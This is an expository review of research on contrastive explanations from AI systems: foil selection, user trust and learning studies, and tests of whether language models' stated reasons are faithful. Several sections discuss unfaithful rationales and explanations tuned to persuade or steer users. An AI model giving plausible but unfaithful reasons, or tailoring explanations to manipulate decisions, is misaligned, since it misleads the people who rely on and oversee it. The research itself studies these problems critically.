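One example is a simplified version of a program that helps the Dutch police identify fraudulent web shops. A complaint normally leads to an investigation, and if the shop's web address is also suspicious, the program concludes that the shop is fraudulent. The program disregards the complaint if the complainant has withdrawn it, unless the police already know the owner. It also disregards the suspicious address if it is registered with the chamber of commerce, unless the registration was recently withdrawn.

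Suppose both "unless" clauses apply, the program concludes that the shop is fraudulent, and someone asks why. Borg and Bex take the foil to be every argument that directly attacks the conclusion, which here means the two exceptions. Their explanation consists of whatever both supports the conclusion and defeats the foil. The fact that the police know the owner defeats the exception about the complaint, and the recent withdrawal of the registration defeats the exception about registration. A user who states no foil gets both reasons. Together they are also the full explanation of the conclusion, so here too, covering all the foils does not shorten the explanation.

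The attackers may also not be what the questioner had in mind. A shopkeeper who asks why the police think the shop is fraudulent is probably contrasting this with being found honest, not with an exception to a rule. Borg and Bex also consider using the opposite conclusion as the foil if some argument supports it, but in this example no argument supports the shop being honest. They don't think one strategy could suit every application. For a loan decision the foil is the opposite answer, while for a medical diagnosis it could be any other disease. The program also can't rank the attackers, because it records only that they attack.

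Attacks between arguments help to exclude unreasonable foils. In *Modeling Contrastiveness in Argumentation*, Borg and Bex require the fact and the foil to be connected through attacks, either directly or through other arguments. This serves the same purpose as Lipton's requirement of a largely similar history and, for agents, Winikoff's requirement of a shared choice in the tree.

A question can remain ambiguous even when it states the foil, the alternative that did not occur. Suppose someone asks why John got a loan and Harry didn't. "John earns more than 100,000" explains John's loan without reference to Harry. "John was first, and only one person could get a loan" gives a reason for John's loan that also excluded Harry. Under Lipton's condition, John's income explains the contrast only if Harry earned less.

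### Full, contrastive or no explanation

Winikoff tested his explanations on people recruited online, using three short scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a team of search-and-rescue drones. One group read a full explanation of what the system did, another read a contrastive explanation, and a third read none. After he excluded people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent ratings of trust, 104 of the 161 responses remained, or about 35 per group.

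| Median trust, out of 5 | Full explanation | No explanation | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.0 | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Search-and-rescue drones | 3.17 | 3.5 | 3.67 |

Contrastive explanations led to significantly higher trust than full ones for both systems, though the difference was barely significant for the drones. (Elsewhere the paper swaps the two systems' median trust scores for full explanations, but full explanations have the lowest median for both systems either way.) Neither kind of explanation led to significantly different trust from no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read contrastive explanations were more confident that the robot had done the right thing than people who read full ones, and in one of these they felt they understood it better. The two groups rated the quality and level of detail of their explanations about equally.

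In two other scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. He cites a similar result from Frank Kaptein and colleagues, whose participants were less likely to follow a system's recommendations when it explained them. Kaptein's team suspected this may have been because the explanations told people what they already knew.

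His full explanations give some support to both ideas. The full explanation for the robot's first action, taking the ingredients from the cupboard, contains the statements that it hadn't collected the ingredients, that it hadn't collected everything it needed and that it wanted to collect everything it needed. In the last two drone scenarios, a wording error may also explain some of the drones' lower trust ratings. The drone is delivering supplies, but the full explanation refers to a task of guiding the person who is waiting for them, and the contrastive versions leave that line out.

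### The pancake and the charging station

At the end of the survey, all participants saw both explanations for each scenario and chose the one they preferred. The full wording of the scenarios, which appears in Winikoff's extended version, helps explain why the results were so mixed.

| What the system did | Reason in the contrastive explanation | Preferred explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Took the ingredients from the cupboard | They were all at home | Contrastive |
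| Mixed the batter by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station with a low battery | It was not at the charging station | Full |
| Gave supplies to a rescuer | It was there with the supplies and hadn't delivered them | No clear preference |
| Flew towards the supply depot | It had no supplies and wasn't at the depot | No clear preference |

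In the pancake example, the software used tossing the pancake in the air as the foil. The first side being done was an equally good reason to toss it, so the filter removed that factor and left only the spatula. The text that participants read didn't mention tossing. Winikoff thinks people probably weren't considering it, which fits the evidence that people's foils follow what seems likely in hindsight. Someone watching a robot flip a pancake is more likely to wonder why it did so just then rather than leaving the pancake to cook. The answer is that the first side was done, which the filter had removed from the explanation.

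Explaining the robot's choice against every valid foil may not have helped. If tossing the pancake was the only other option in the robot's tree, the combined explanation would have been the same answer about the spatula. The tree may have had no branch for leaving the pancake in the pan, because that is not a way of flipping it.

The charging station scenario looks like a clearer case of the same problem, though Winikoff doesn't discuss it in these terms. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer but flew towards a charging station instead. Most people would want to know why it wasn't guiding the rescuer, and the reason was its low battery. The software's foil, however, was charging the battery. A low battery is a reason both to charge and to fly to a charger, so the filter removed it from the explanation. Participants read that the drone flew to the charging station instead of charging because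 it wasn't at the station yet. This scenario produced the clearest preference in the study.

Here the explanation did include its foil, so readers can see which question the system answered, but their own question remains unanswered. Winikoff recommends letting users specify the foil themselves, as Krarup and colleagues do. This would have helped in both cases, provided that the system recognised the foil.

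By contrast, mixing by hand has an obvious alternative, which is using a mixer. Anyone told that the robot has no mixer will assume that this is the foil, so the short answer fits the question. Contrastive explanations seem to have done well where the software's foil was easy to guess and badly where it wasn't, though six scenarios are too few to establish this.

### What higher trust is worth

The pancake and charging station scenarios were also the two in which people were less confident with the full explanation than with none. People preferred the full explanation in these scenarios, but it seems to have made them doubt the system. Measuring only preferences would not have revealed this.

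Trust also has limits as a measure. Winikoff aims for *appropriate* trust, which should depend on how well a system performs. His systems acted sensibly in every scenario, so more trust was always better, and an explanation that made people trust any system more, even a bad one, would have scored just as well. To distinguish appropriate trust from indiscriminate trust, an experimenter would have to include scenarios where the system makes mistakes and check that trust falls.

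A short explanation can earn more trust than a full one by leaving out the factor that would have revealed a mistake. Suppose the robot had flipped the pancake far too early. "Because I have a spatula" would still be true, and it would give the user no reason to suspect anything. The full explanation would have to mention the robot's belief that the first side was done, and anyone looking at the pancake could see that this was wrong.

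Trust ratings also depend on the person giving them. In Winikoff's study, they correlated with people's general trust in technology, at 0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the drones. Other researchers have asked people to use explanations in a task. Winikoff cites a study of self-driving cars by Daniel Omeiza and colleagues in which contrastive explanations, compared with ordinary ones, didn't improve people's understanding but did help them assign responsibility for a collision or near miss. Another study, of exercise recommendations, measured what people learned from an explanation.

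## Why an exercise was recommended, answered by predicting the user's own choice

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that recommends exercises and explains each one against the exercise a person would probably have chosen instead. They objected to the usual ways of finding a foil. Using the output nearest to the system's own reflects how the system ranks the options, which may not be how people rank them. Asking people to decide first reveals the exact foil, but earlier studies found that people dislike getting advice after they have made up their minds.

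Winikoff measured trust, but Buçinca and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an explanation makes people better at the task when they no longer have the AI's help. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina had found in 2022 that AI recommendations with explanations didn't improve people's own decisions, even when the explanations contained facts worth learning.

### From two sets of weights to one explanation

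The task is to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired, not overweight and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys group and indoor activities. The system has four parts:

1. A task model picks the exercise to recommend, which is the fact. For Natalie it picks pilates.
2. A model of human choices ranks the exercises as untrained people would. Its favourite, other than the fact, becomes the foil. For Natalie this is resistance training.
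3. A comparison works out in which respects each of the two exercises is better.
4. A language model, GPT-4, puts the result into words and adds everyday facts, such as that cardio helps with weight loss.

Both models score an exercise with the same linear function:

f = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₇g₇

Each g measures how well the exercise fits the person in one respect, and each weight w sets how much that respect counts. Two of the seven terms penalize exercises that are too hard or too easy for the person. Three cover the possible goals: cardio, muscle and flexibility. A goal term is 1 if the exercise serves a goal the person has, −1 if it fails to, and 0 if the person doesn't have that goal. The last two cover the person's preferences for indoors or outdoors and for company or solitude. Each is 1 if the exercise matches the preference and 0 if it doesn't.

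The weights come from comparisons between pairs of exercises. An expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement, sorted exercises for 12 fictional people, which gave 322 pairs of a better and a worse exercise. A program then looked for weights that gave the better exercise the higher score. For the model of human choices, 20 online workers answered 100 questions, and each exercise they chose was treated as better than the six they didn't choose. On data not used in training, the expert's model ordered 86% of pairs correctly and the model of human choices 69%, where guessing would get 50%.

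The invented numbers below show how the parts fit together for Natalie. They leave out intensity, and cardio isn't one of her goals.

| Term | Pilates | Resistance training | Expert's weight | Untrained people's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Flexibility | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Indoors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the expert's weights, pilates scores 3 and resistance training scores 1, so the system recommends pilates. With the other weights, resistance training scores 4 and pilates scores 0, so resistance training becomes the foil. The comparison multiplies each term by the expert's weight, then subtracts the result for the foil (resistance training) from the result for the fact (pilates). Pilates leads by 6 on flexibility, trails by 4 on muscle, and ties on the two preferences. The explanation therefore gives flexibility as the reason for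 pilates, includes muscle as a point against it, and omits the two preferences, as Lipton's difference condition requires.

These are the two explanations of the recommendation for Natalie, in condensed form:

| | Full explanation | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative | None | Many people would choose resistance training |
| Intensity | Low to moderate, which suits her fitness | |
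| Goals | Pilates helps to build muscle and increase flexibility | Resistance training may build muscle better, but pilates does more for flexibility |
| Preferences | People usually do it in a group and can do it indoors | |

Only the contrastive explanation mentions a drawback of pilates. Someone who favoured resistance training could agree with everything in the full explanation and still not know what was wrong with their own choice.

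The two explanations also differ in where their reasons come from. GPT-4 received the results of the comparison for the contrastive explanation, but for the full one it received Natalie's description, the recommended exercise and a general list of what the expert considers, and had to work out the reasons itself. The full explanation is therefore less certain to be faithful to the scoring function, and any advantage of the contrastive one may be partly due to this difference.

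The system uses the model of human choices only to supply the foil. In the invented example, people choose wrongly because they care too much about muscle and too little about flexibility. Comparing the two columns of weights would reveal this, but the system never does so. It addresses the choice that people probably made without explaining why they made it.

### What people learned

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 American adults online and analysed the answers of 628, after excluding people who had answered too quickly or too slowly, and some who seemed not to be trying. Participants first chose exercises for five fictional people by themselves, then for 14 more under the conditions of their group, then for another five by themselves. The last five choices measured learning, with an adjustment for how well each person had done on the first five. There were five groups:

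- People in the no-AI group had no help.
- The full-explanation group saw a recommendation with all its reasons.
- The predicted-foil group saw the contrastive explanation described above.
- The random-foil group saw the same kind of explanation, but with a foil drawn at random from the other six exercises.
- The own-answer group chose first and then read why the recommendation was better than their choice. If they had already agreed with the AI, they read a full explanation.

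| Group | Correct afterwards, without AI | Effect size against no AI (95% interval) | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | | |
| Full explanation | 39% | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.57) | not significant |
| Random foil | 41% | 0.40 (0.13 to 0.67) | 0.02 |
| Own answer | 43% | 0.47 (0.19 to 0.74) | 0.006 |
| Predicted foil | 47% | 0.65 (0.37 to 0.94) | 0.00004 |

The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The p-values are adjusted for the number of comparisons Buçinca and colleagues made.

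The main result is that people learned more from the predicted foil than from the full explanation, with an effect size of 0.35 (0.11 to 0.60) and an adjusted p of 0.02. This is a gain of 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. The own-answer group's lead over the full explanation was smaller, at 0.16 (−0.08 to 0.40), and not significant.

Two problems weaken the comparisons with no AI. The no-AI group never found out whether its answers were right and read nothing about the exercises, so it had little to learn from, and its answers didn't improve over the session. Buçinca and colleagues also excluded people who scored below 20% or kept giving the same answer, but only from the groups with AI. Neither problem affects the comparison between the predicted foil and the full explanation in the same way, so it deserves more weight.

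### How much the right foil matters

A random foil did somewhat worse than a predicted one, 41% against 47%. The effect size was 0.26 (0.02 to 0.50), with an adjusted p of 0.09, which Buçinca and colleagues call marginally significant. If the point of a contrastive explanation is to answer the question a person actually has, the difference should be much larger.

Average scores were only two percentage points higher with a random foil than with the full explanation, but eight points higher with a predicted foil, so most of the gain seems to come from choosing the foil well rather than from the contrastive form. But the evidence is too weak to rule out that any sensible foil would do nearly as well. The choice of foil also doesn't easily explain why the own-answer group, whose foil was certain to be right, scored slightly lower than the predicted-foil group. That difference wasn't significant,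 though, and the own-answer group read its explanations after committing to an answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the foil.

Buçinca and colleagues think the random foil did well because all seven exercises meet some of a person's needs. In medicine, where most treatments would be useless or harmful for a given patient, they expect a random foil to waste the doctor's time. A random draw would also pick the predicted foil about one time in six.

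A simpler reason may be that nobody in these groups had asked a question. They saw the explanation before they chose, and it named its foil, so they could learn something about boxing even if they had never thought of it. A foil they hadn't considered would therefore matter less than in Winikoff's charging station scenario, where people already had a question and the explanation addressed something else.

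The experiment also had no group whose foil was the task model's own second choice, the default in several earlier methods. In a separate check on 1,000 fictional people, that second choice matched the exercise picked by the model of human choices 63% of the time. A designer with no data on human choices would therefore have used the same foil in most cases, and nobody knows how much of the learning came from the other 37%.

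### Following the AI when it is wrong

Learning didn't clearly worsen the decisions people made with the AI's help. They were right 56% of the time with a predicted foil, 57% when they answered first and 58% with a full explanation. The differences weren't significant, although the interval for the predicted foil (−0.39 to 0.10) doesn't rule out a modest loss. The recommendations themselves were right in ten of the 14 tasks, or 71%, so people would have done better by accepting every one.

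In the other four tasks, the researchers deliberately made the system recommend a wrong exercise. People with AI help got these right 14% of the time, compared with 29% without it. Those with help accepted the wrong recommendation 58% of the time with a full explanation or a predicted foil, 54% with a random foil, and 59% when they had answered first. Buçinca and colleagues had thought that seeing two options might make people more critical, as a second opinion did in earlier studies. They suspect it didn't because the foil was even worse than the recommendation, so the explanation correctly showed why the recommendation was the better of two wrong answers.

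The wrong recommendations were also tempting, because they came from the model of human choices. Their explanations were unfaithful because the system recommended an exercise that untrained people would like, then justified it with the expert's weights, which had not produced it. Each statement about the exercises could be true while the explanation was wrong about where the recommendation came from. A real system wouldn't need to simulate its errors like this, but participants had no way of noticing.

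How people felt about the system depended more on when they got the explanation than on the foil. The own-answer group felt less competent and less connected to the AI than the other groups with AI, and the measure of connection included trust. People who saw a foil before deciding felt freer in their choices than those who saw a full explanation or had their own answer criticised. The groups didn't differ significantly in enjoyment or mental effort. The lower ratings are a drawback of making people decide first to get the foil, and needn't apply to a planner that waits for the user to ask a question.

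People rated the system about equally whether the foil was predicted or random, and how competent they felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. A satisfaction survey would therefore not have shown which foil taught them more. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalized AI advice on a financial decision, similarly warns that judging systems by users' impressions could mean rejecting one that protects their decisions and accepting one they like but follow too readily.

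### Telling people what many people choose

The screen introduced the foil with the sentence "Many people would choose resistance training for Natalie." The model behind this claim was rough. The 20 workers often disagreed with one another and picked the right exercise only 30% of the time. Pooling their answers cancelled out many individual mistakes, so the model's first choice matched the expert's for 60% of 50 new fictional people. When the two matched, the system used the model's second choice as the foil and still presented it as what many people would choose. In the random-foil group, the screen used the same wording to introduce an exercise picked by chance.

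When people turned down the recommendation, they were more likely to pick the foil if the screen had mentioned it than if they had read a full explanation. This happened about as often with random foils as with predicted ones, so Buçinca and colleagues attribute it to the presence of a foil rather than its quality. The experiment can't separate the effect of mentioning an exercise from the effect of calling it popular, but evidence from medicine suggests that popularity matters. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians often decided between treatments by choosing the one that an AI system showed to be more common.

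A designer could leave out which exercise is popular. Buçinca and colleagues suggest showing only the consideration that people tend to overlook, such as the link between cardio and weight loss, without naming either exercise. Where official guidelines exist, they suggest using the recommended treatment as the foil. Clinicians interviewed for a 2021 study by Maia Jacobs and colleagues wanted this kind of comparison with the existing standard of care. Using a guideline would also replace a shaky claim about what people do with a claim that the reader can look up.

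### Choosing the foil from the situation

A sample of strangers' choices is of little use for predicting what a user expected in an office where one employee programmed the lights. In *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024) instead use the office's rules and the user's history with them to identify the rule the user most probably expected to fire, and they take that rule's action as the foil.

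Their method starts by asking what happened. If there was an error, the expected rule is the last one that fired before it. If a rule fired, or if nothing happened at all, the method scores the candidate rules on up to four points:

- how many conditions the candidate shares with the rule that fired, as a fraction of all the different conditions in the two rules (this is unavailable if no rule fired)
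- whether the user wrote the candidate rule
- how often it has fired
- how often the system has explained it before

In the main example, Alice leaves a meeting while a few colleagues stay in the room. She sees people in the hallway, assumes the meeting is over, and wonders why the light by the door is still orange. The system disregards other rules that would also have turned the light orange, which leaves three candidates.

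| Rule | Shared conditions | Written by Alice | Times fired | Times explained | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green if the meeting room is empty | 0.333 | yes | 65 | 3 | 0.830 |
| Off in the evening | 0 | yes | 90 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Blue if rain is likely at lunchtime | 0 | no | 4 | 4 | 0.356 |

A standard ranking method called TOPSIS produces the final score. It rescales the columns to make them comparable and gives them equal weight. It then measures each candidate's distance from an ideal rule, which has the best value in every column, and from a worst rule, which has the lowest value in every column. The final score is the distance from the worst rule divided by the sum of the two distances. For the green light, the score is 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.075) ≈ 0.83. Alice receives the explanation that the light is orange instead of green because the system has detected people in the meeting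 room.

Herbold and colleagues tried the method on four scenarios of their own, without users. They decided what Alice was expecting and made up the counts in the table, so the example shows how the method works but not how accurately it predicts what a user expects.

One of their other scenarios shows that counting past events reveals little about what a person expects at a given time of day. Alice arrives at nine in the morning, finds the light off, and wonders why it isn't green. No rule has fired, so there are no shared conditions to count. Suppose she has never had an explanation before, and the other figures are those in the table. She wrote both the green rule and the evening rule, but the evening rule has fired more often, so it now ranks higher. The system would therefore explain why the light hadn't switched off, even though Alice can see that it is off.

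Buçinca and colleagues learned their foils from choices people actually made, but only from the average of 20 people. Herbold and colleagues use information about one user in one situation, but the four scores are their own hypothesis about what shapes expectations. The score for shared conditions at least depends on what actually happened, which fits Besch and Gerstenberg's finding that people infer foils with hindsight. The model of human choices does not use the recommendation, except to exclude it as a foil. That is less of a fault in a decision aid, because its users have to make their own choice anyway.

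### From the average person to a particular one

Buçinca and colleagues expect that modeling each user individually would give better foils and more learning, and cite the disagreement among their 20 workers as a reason to do so. Individuals also differed in how much they gained. With predicted foils, people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low. No such gap appeared with full explanations, so one design may not suit everyone.

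Later research has come close to such a model but hasn't produced one. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), GPT-4o receives 20 of a person's earlier choices between two meals for managing diabetes and predicts how likely that person is to choose correctly next time. Because there are only two meals, predicting that a person is likely to choose wrongly also identifies the meal they are likely to choose, which could serve as the foil. This wouldn't work with seven exercises, because the prediction wouldn't identify which of the six wrong exercises the person would choose.

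Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have long records of each user's choices. In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) use these records to explain why one item ranks above another. The explanation lists items from the user's history whose removal would reverse the order. In the simplest version, each past item gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for how much it supports the higher-ranked item and one for how much it supports the lower-ranked item. The method multiplies the first score by one minus the second. A film that scores 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.18, while one that scores 0.6 and 0.1 gets 0.54, so a film that strongly supports both items counts for little. The reasons come from the user's own history, but during training the method draws the foil, the lower-ranked item, at random from the items ranked second to tenth. Varasteh and colleagues present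 this as a test of feasibility, and they measure whether removing the listed items reverses the ranking, not whether users wanted that comparison.

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the exercise experiment or a field test of predicted foils. The final test came in the same session as the practice, so the gains might not last a week, and the participants were not professionals with years of habits to correct. Two other experiments give some reason to want a longer test. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, and their later skill depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback that helped people regulate their use of an AI assistant left them close to the level of people who had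 never had one. Both results suggest that it is hard to keep people reasoning for themselves, and unusual to raise them above an unassisted group, as the predicted foil did.

A better model of the user would also be a better tool for persuasion. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, fitted explanations to each of 167 participants' decision criteria. They warn that such explanations can steer people, especially when the explanations are inaccurate but plausible. A system that predicts that Natalie's adviser would pick resistance training can choose its argument against that option, whether or not pilates is the right answer. Buçinca and colleagues propose showing contrastive explanations only when the AI is confident. *Annie, Are You Okay?* recommends that a system disclose which outcome it is arguing for and how personal information changed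 its argument, and show an unpersonalized comparison alongside.

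## Explanations that a system gives in its own words

Some recommendations in the exercise experiment came with reasons that had played no part in producing them. This can happen whenever a system explains itself in everyday language, because a program can learn how people justify their actions without having access to how another program chooses its actions.

### Players' reasons for a program's moves

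In the arcade game Frogger, a frog has to cross a road full of cars and then a river on floating logs. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) wanted to make a program that plays Frogger explain each move as a human player would. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud while playing and had them match their remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs of a move and a reason. From these they wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences for any situation in the game, so that they could check a network's output against a known right answer.

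The network worked like a translation program, turning the board before the move, the move itself and the board afterwards into a sentence. On three maps, it gave the right kind of reason 69% to 80% of the time, compared with 17% to 20% for always giving the most common kind.

Ehsan and colleagues then asked 53 people to imagine depending on robots to fetch their food. Three robots made identical moves, but one gave the network's reasons, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. People were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons, and one participant wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot". Neither of the other robots gave any reason in words, so the ranking mainly shows that people prefer getting a reason to getting none.

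For *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues trained a network directly on what players said. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while the player explained it aloud, and software transcribed the explanation, which the player could then correct. Sixty players supplied more than 2,000 explained moves. One version of the network received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, and the other received the whole board. For the same move to the right, the first version generated "I had cars to the left and in front of me". The second generated an explanation that a more central position would leave more time to react to a car from either side.

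The frog can move in four directions or stand still, so every action has only four foils. The sentence about the cars explains why the frog didn't go left or forward, but not why it didn't wait or go back. Nobody had asked the players which alternatives they were ruling out, so the network reproduced whatever contrasts they happened to mention. Those were the contrasts drawn by a person making the move rather than by someone watching it.

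In the first user study, 128 people watched five moves, each with three explanations: the network's, the best one the researchers could find from a player, and one drawn at random from the collection. They rated the network's explanations above the random ones and below the best human ones. In the second study, 65 people compared the two versions of the network. They preferred the whole-board version by 48 to 15 for confidence in the agent, by 46 to 17 for a robot that had made a mistake, and by 45 to 18 for a robot that had done something unexpected.

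### Why these are justifications

The network never received the agent's calculations, so two programs that made the same move in the same position for different reasons would have got the same explanation. In the 2017 version, the input also included the board after the move, which meant an explanation could draw on events that followed the agent's choice.

The first study of 2019 went further in this direction, because people watched moves made by human players, not by an agent. One of the four ratings was still for whether the explanation helped people understand "why the agent behaved as it did".

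Ehsan and colleagues defined a rationale as an explanation based on how a human would think, which need not reveal how the agent decides. They accepted the loss of accuracy in return for speed and ease of understanding. An agent trained by Q-learning learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each move in each situation, then picks the move with the highest expected reward. The literal explanation, that the chosen move had the highest expected reward, would be true, but an onlooker would learn almost nothing from it.

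One participant preferred the whole-board version after a mistake because it would let them "fix a problem within that reasoning". But the reasoning came from the players in the training data, so correcting it would not fix the agent's mistake. The preferred version may even be the worse guide to the agent's decisions. Ehsan and colleagues had found that a Q-learning agent plays well when it receives only a small window of the board, and an explanation from the whole-board network could cite a log outside that window.

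### True, convincing and misread

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful to what produced the output. The Frogger studies measured plausibility.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that even a faithful explanation can mislead, because people read intentions into the causes it lists. It cites a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which people attributed emotions and aims to moving geometric shapes. Similarly, someone who sees a translation program always give "doctor" a masculine form may conclude that the program believes all doctors are men.

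Jacovi and Goldberg's main case is a type of text classifier with two parts. The first part highlights some words, and the second part chooses a label from those words alone. Researchers had considered the highlights faithful because the second part received nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. If the first part has learned that "Iran" often occurs in negative reviews, it could choose a negative label because of "Iran" and then highlight "disappointed", which leads the second part to the same label.

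The highlight would correctly show which word the second part used, but a reader would wrongly assume that the program had picked out the important words before judging the review. Jacovi and Goldberg also found that highlights in real systems carried information that no reader would look for. A separate classifier that received only the positions of the highlighted words could predict one system's verdicts on film reviews 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

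Jacovi and Goldberg argue that designers should not also aim for plausibility, because the person asking wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. If the decision was wrong, an explanation designed to convince turns an innocent mistake into something closer to a lie. They therefore treat the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, which is stricter than Miller's view that a convincing explanation may sometimes be better than a more likely one.

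The foil also affects which intention a reader infers. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, "because he was thirsty" explains why Elmo drank water rather than nothing, and "because he hates tea" explains why he drank it rather than tea. The first answer attributes a need to Elmo and the second a dislike. The frog's explanations can be misread in the same way. Suppose the explanation for a move forward is "because the path was clear". A reader who wondered why the frog didn't wait may infer that it advances whenever it safely can, while one who wondered why it didn't go right may infer, perhaps wrongly, that the path to the right was blocked.

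Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people understand every explanation against some foil, even when the method's designers did not choose one, so they want systems to state the foil. In their own method, the user names the label they expected and highlights the words that they think support it. If those words lead the classifier to the expected label, the program searches for the fewest extra words that restore the actual one. They ran an automatic version on a news story about a fault in Siemens phones, which a classifier had labelled as technology instead of business. Without its headline, the story would have got the business label. Adding back "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" was enough to restore the technology label. They gave examples like this but did not test the method on users.

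### Supplying the fact that was missing

A language model that chooses among several candidates can also explain why it rejected one of them, supplying both the foil and the reason. The reason is often that the rejected candidate's profile lacks some fact, and an experimenter can test this reason by adding the fact. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with questions accompanied by short profiles of people or films.

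In a pilot with three models and 40 questions, the models gave a contrastive rejection for 20.8% of items when Rastogi only asked for an answer, and for 72.5% when he asked which candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. Their accuracy was about 68% either way. In both conditions, about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the supposedly missing fact was in the profile.

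One question in the main test asked which of two films had the director who died later, *The Hole* or *Nootrukku Nooru*. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* from six candidates. It had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, it wrote, because the profile "does not mention the director's death". Rastogi then made four separate edits and asked again after each one:

| Profile edited | Added: the director died in 2010 | Added: a sentence about a season of Chilean football |
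|---|---|---|
| *The Hole in the Wall*, which the model had rejected | Switched to this film | Kept its choice |
| *The Subterraneans*, which the model had not mentioned | Kept its choice | Kept its choice |

The edits differ in content across the columns and in location across the rows. The football sentence was about as long as the other one, so it tests whether any addition to a profile would change the answer. Adding the fact to the unmentioned film's profile tests whether it helps any candidate that lacks it. The statement about the director came from another film's profile and wasn't true of *The Hole in the Wall*, but this didn't matter because the only fault given in the model's explanation was that the profile didn't mention a death.

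On this item, the stated reason passed the test, since the model changed its choice only when the missing fact was added where the model had missed it. The change didn't improve the answer, because *The Hole in the Wall* is a different film from *The Hole*, and the model switched to the one that the question wasn't about.

Rastogi ran the test on 1,264 items in three parts. The first part used three models and four candidates per question, the second used three other models, and the third used the first three models with six candidates. Each part had four comparisons, and the table gives the eight from the first and third parts. Each pair of counts gives the number of items where only the first edit moved the choice to the edited candidate, then the number where only the second edit did.

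| Edits compared | Four candidates | Corrected p | Six candidates | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both at the rejected candidate | 25 to 7 | 0.021 | 32 to 15 | 0.15 |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both at the unmentioned candidate | 17 to 6 | 0.24 | 22 to 5 | 0.017 |
| Missing fact, at the rejected or the unmentioned candidate | 34 to 18 | 0.24 | 51 to 25 | 0.035 |
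| Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected or the unmentioned candidate | 19 to 9 | 0.35 | 36 to 9 | 0.0008 |

Four of the twelve comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and all four are in this table. None remained significant with the second set of models.

The most reliable evidence that the stated reasons mattered is the first result, 25 to 7, which remained significant whichever of the three models Rastogi left out. But the effect was small, since the missing fact gained the rejected candidate only 18 more choices than an irrelevant sentence did, about 5% of the roughly 380 usable items. A low rate doesn't by itself mean the reasons were false, because a candidate can still be the wrong answer once its profile is complete.

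Rastogi had designed the experiment to detect an effect for the unmentioned candidate. If a model really rejects candidates for lacking a date of death, adding one should help any candidate without one. With four candidates, the result was in the expected direction, 17 to 6, but only 23 items contributed to the comparison because the edits rarely changed a choice. The p-value was 0.035 before correction and 0.24 after the correction multiplied it by seven. With six candidates, the same comparison remained significant after correction, but without Mistral-7B it would not have been significant even before correction.

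In the strongest result, which has nothing to do with reasons, the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate than when he added it to the unmentioned one, 36 to 9. Before any edit, the models had given the rejected candidate about twice the probability of the unmentioned one. When asked what they had ruled out, they tended to name their own runner-up, and almost any edit to that candidate could change the choice. The foil in such an explanation is therefore the model's nearest alternative, which may not be the one the user has in mind.

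There are other reasons for caution. The two kinds of added sentence differed in how naturally they read, and on the third of items where they were most alike in naturalness, the main effect weakened to an uncorrected p of 0.10. An early version of the software misread 17% of the answers checked, often because a model had named the rejected candidate last, and with that error six comparisons would have survived instead of four. The six models were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems. The models also made a new decision each time a question was repeated, without seeing the earlier rejection, so Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the original rejection.

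### Stated reasons in larger models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, and measured the gain as

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

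If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, it achieves 30% of the possible improvement. The models' explanations achieved between 11% and 37%. The observers were five other language models, so the result may not carry over to people.

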